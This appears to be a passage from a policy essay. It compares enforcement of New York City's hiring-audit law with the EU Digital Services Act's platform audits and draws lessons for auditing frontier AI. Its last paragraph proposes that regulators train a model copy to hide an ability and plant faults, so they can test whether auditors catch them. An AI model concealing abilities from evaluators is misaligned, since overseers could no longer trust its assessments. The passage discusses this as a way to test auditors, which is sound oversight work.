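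Neither study could measure any harm the law prevented, because the law created no central record of tools or results from before 2023. The Pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues analyzed might provide a partial baseline because they end in 2022. If researchers could obtain later records from the company, they could compare positions in New York City with similar ones elsewhere, provided the records covered enough of both.

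### What the state found when it checked the city

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025 his office concluded that enforcement was "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

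*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 problems. If all of those were real violations, the department detected about 6% of them. At that detection rate, even a company under review would expect to gain from a violation unless the fine were at least about 17 times the profit.

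The department had also received only two complaints in two years. When state auditors made 12 test calls to the city about automated hiring tools, only three reached the right place. The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said applicants often did not know an employer was using AI to screen them. The department struggled to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their tools nor posted audits.

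Enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations under these conditions. Suppose one in 20 applicants suspects that an audit is missing, one in 50 of those who suspect it calls the city, and a quarter of the calls reach the right office. The city would then receive one usable complaint for every 4,000 applicants.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that Levine has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

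These changes make better enforcement more likely, but they don't yet show that it has improved. State auditors could test this by repeating the Comptroller's check on a new sample of companies after the department has finished with them. If the department found 12 of 17 problems, for example, instead of one, its detection rate would have risen from about 6% to 71%.

The department will still struggle to learn which employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues say Local Law 144 gives it no power to investigate proactively, although WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas under the department's consumer protection powers. If those powers extend to hiring cases, the department could ask an employer which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them. Amending the law to make every employer above a certain size answer those questions in a short yearly statement, with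 a penalty for false answers, would be more reliable. The city could then count the employers the law covers and, with a public register of audits, calculate what share of them have audits.

### The yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The coverage problem is much smaller under Article 37 of the DSA because the European Commission publishes a list of the services the article covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) describes the audits as a check on whether platforms apply their content moderation policies. The audits also cover duties such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, explaining recommendations and keeping a public archive of advertisements.

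The first services had to complete an audit by August 2024 and publish the report within about three months. Most of the work went to large accounting and consulting firms. Meta and Google hired EY, TikTok hired KPMG, and X hired FTI Consulting. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, chose Holistic AI, a specialist in auditing algorithms.

The act sets several conditions for independence. An auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may audit the same company under Article 37 for at most ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor could come to depend on one client over that long a period.

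Hartmann and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which consultants cater to a client's interests and a weak audit makes the company look responsible. They also cite concern about "audit capture", in which a large company uses its market power against its auditors. The paper appeared before the first audit reports, so these are plausible risks rather than findings about any particular audit.

Under the act's normal schedule, the first group of services should have completed three rounds of audits by the autumn of 2026. Comparing the auditors' overall opinions from year to year would reveal little, because the overall opinion is negative if a service fails even one duty.

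Suppose an auditor tests 40 duties in the first year and finds that a platform has failed ten. The platform corrects six of these failures, but the next audit finds five new ones. The total falls only from ten to nine and the overall opinion stays negative, even though the platform corrected most of the original failures. A regulator can see that progress only by tracking each failure from year to year. It must also check whether the auditor, the scope or the interpretation of a duty has changed, since any of these could make performance appear to improve or decline.

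The most useful test of enforcement is whether the Commission acts on what auditors find. Its first fine under the DSA, against X, provides little evidence of this. The Commission opened that investigation in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audits were due. X's later audit may have supplied further evidence, but it could not have prompted the case. Whenever it opens or closes a case, the Commission could state whether an auditor had already reported the fault, which would make its use of audits easier to judge.

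### Where each regime is weak

The two laws fail in different places, so a legislature that copied the better parts of each would avoid several of these problems.

| Possible failure | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies | The Commission lists every covered service, but systems with fewer users escape |
| Standards | A precise ratio, with no minimum | Broad duties on systemic risk that leave much to the auditor's judgment |
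| Access | The vendor usually holds the model and data, but has no duties under the law | Companies must give auditors the relevant data and access to their premises |
| Independence | The employer hires and pays the auditor | The platform hires and pays the auditor, with limits on other work and length of service |
| Enforcement | The city found one problem where the state found at least 17 | Large fines are available, but the first fine came from a case that began before the audits |

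New York needs to fix coverage first, because stricter standards or better auditors would make little difference while an employer can avoid the audit by changing how it describes its hiring process. In the EU, following up on bad audit reports is more urgent than coverage. A platform can reject an auditor's recommendation if it explains why, so the Commission needs to check those explanations and act when they are weak.

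The difference in access also affects how much an audit's results mean. A New York auditor can correctly calculate an impact ratio from a table without knowing whether the employer left anyone out. An auditor under the DSA has the right to see the underlying records, but needs time and expertise to know which ones to request.

### The conditions proposed by the Center for Democracy and Technology

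In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, identified eight factors that it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (CDT, 2026) also warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

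The first warning fits New York well. CDT cites the city's law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior meaningfully. The audits it requires measure selection rates by race and sex but do not test whether the hiring tool predicts job performance or treats older or disabled applicants fairly. The DSA covers a much wider range of harms, so a bigger risk there is that auditors examine a company's procedures for managing a harm without finding out how often the harm occurs.

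The second warning, from CDT, is that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A frontier audit law could repeat New York's mistake by measuring one danger carefully and giving companies a clean report that does not cover the others.

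An audit can protect a company more than the public if it gives the company a favorable document without requiring it to fix problems. Miranda Bogen, a CDT author, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The evidence from New York supports her, since publication alone gave employers little reason to fix a tool and some reason to keep quiet about it. CDT also warns about "regulatory moats", requirements that established companies can afford to meet but new competitors cannot. The concern is reasonable for small hiring vendors but weaker for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

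### What these cases can tell a frontier regulator

Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, so null compliance is less likely than in New York. It could still occur on a smaller scale if developers decide for themselves when a modified model needs a new audit. A regulator could require developers to list all their major models, including those used only inside the company, and to explain why any model on the list had no audit.

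The DSA is a closer comparison because it also applies broad duties to a few powerful companies that hire their own auditors. But many of the harms it covers leave traces in a service that millions of people use, while a frontier auditor may have to judge an ability that nobody has yet misused. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend them to, that people may use a system in ways nobody predicted, and that experts disagree about the main risks. An auditor of a hiring tool has a much easier task, at least when calculating the ratio.

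Small numbers also make it hard to judge whether an audit regime works. If five developers each have an audit, coverage is 100%, but one lenient auditor could account for a fifth of the results. Catastrophes are too rare to show whether audits reduce them, so a regulator should look at lesser faults first. It could count the serious faults discovered by anyone in a year and calculate the share that auditors found first. If auditors found four of ten first, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 12% to 74%. The regulator would need several years of results to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

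Using more than one auditor would provide evidence sooner. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on frontier companies to admit several evaluation organizations and let them report where their conclusions differ. A regulator could then compare the evaluators' lists of faults, as in the earlier example, and estimate how many faults all of them had missed.

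A regulator could also test the auditors directly. A government team could train a copy of a model to hide an ability, or remove one record from a set of safety tests, and give the altered material to an auditor without saying what had been changed. If auditors found only three of ten planted faults, a clean report on a real model would be much less trustworthy. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the regulator should vary them and replace any that auditors have learned to recognize.
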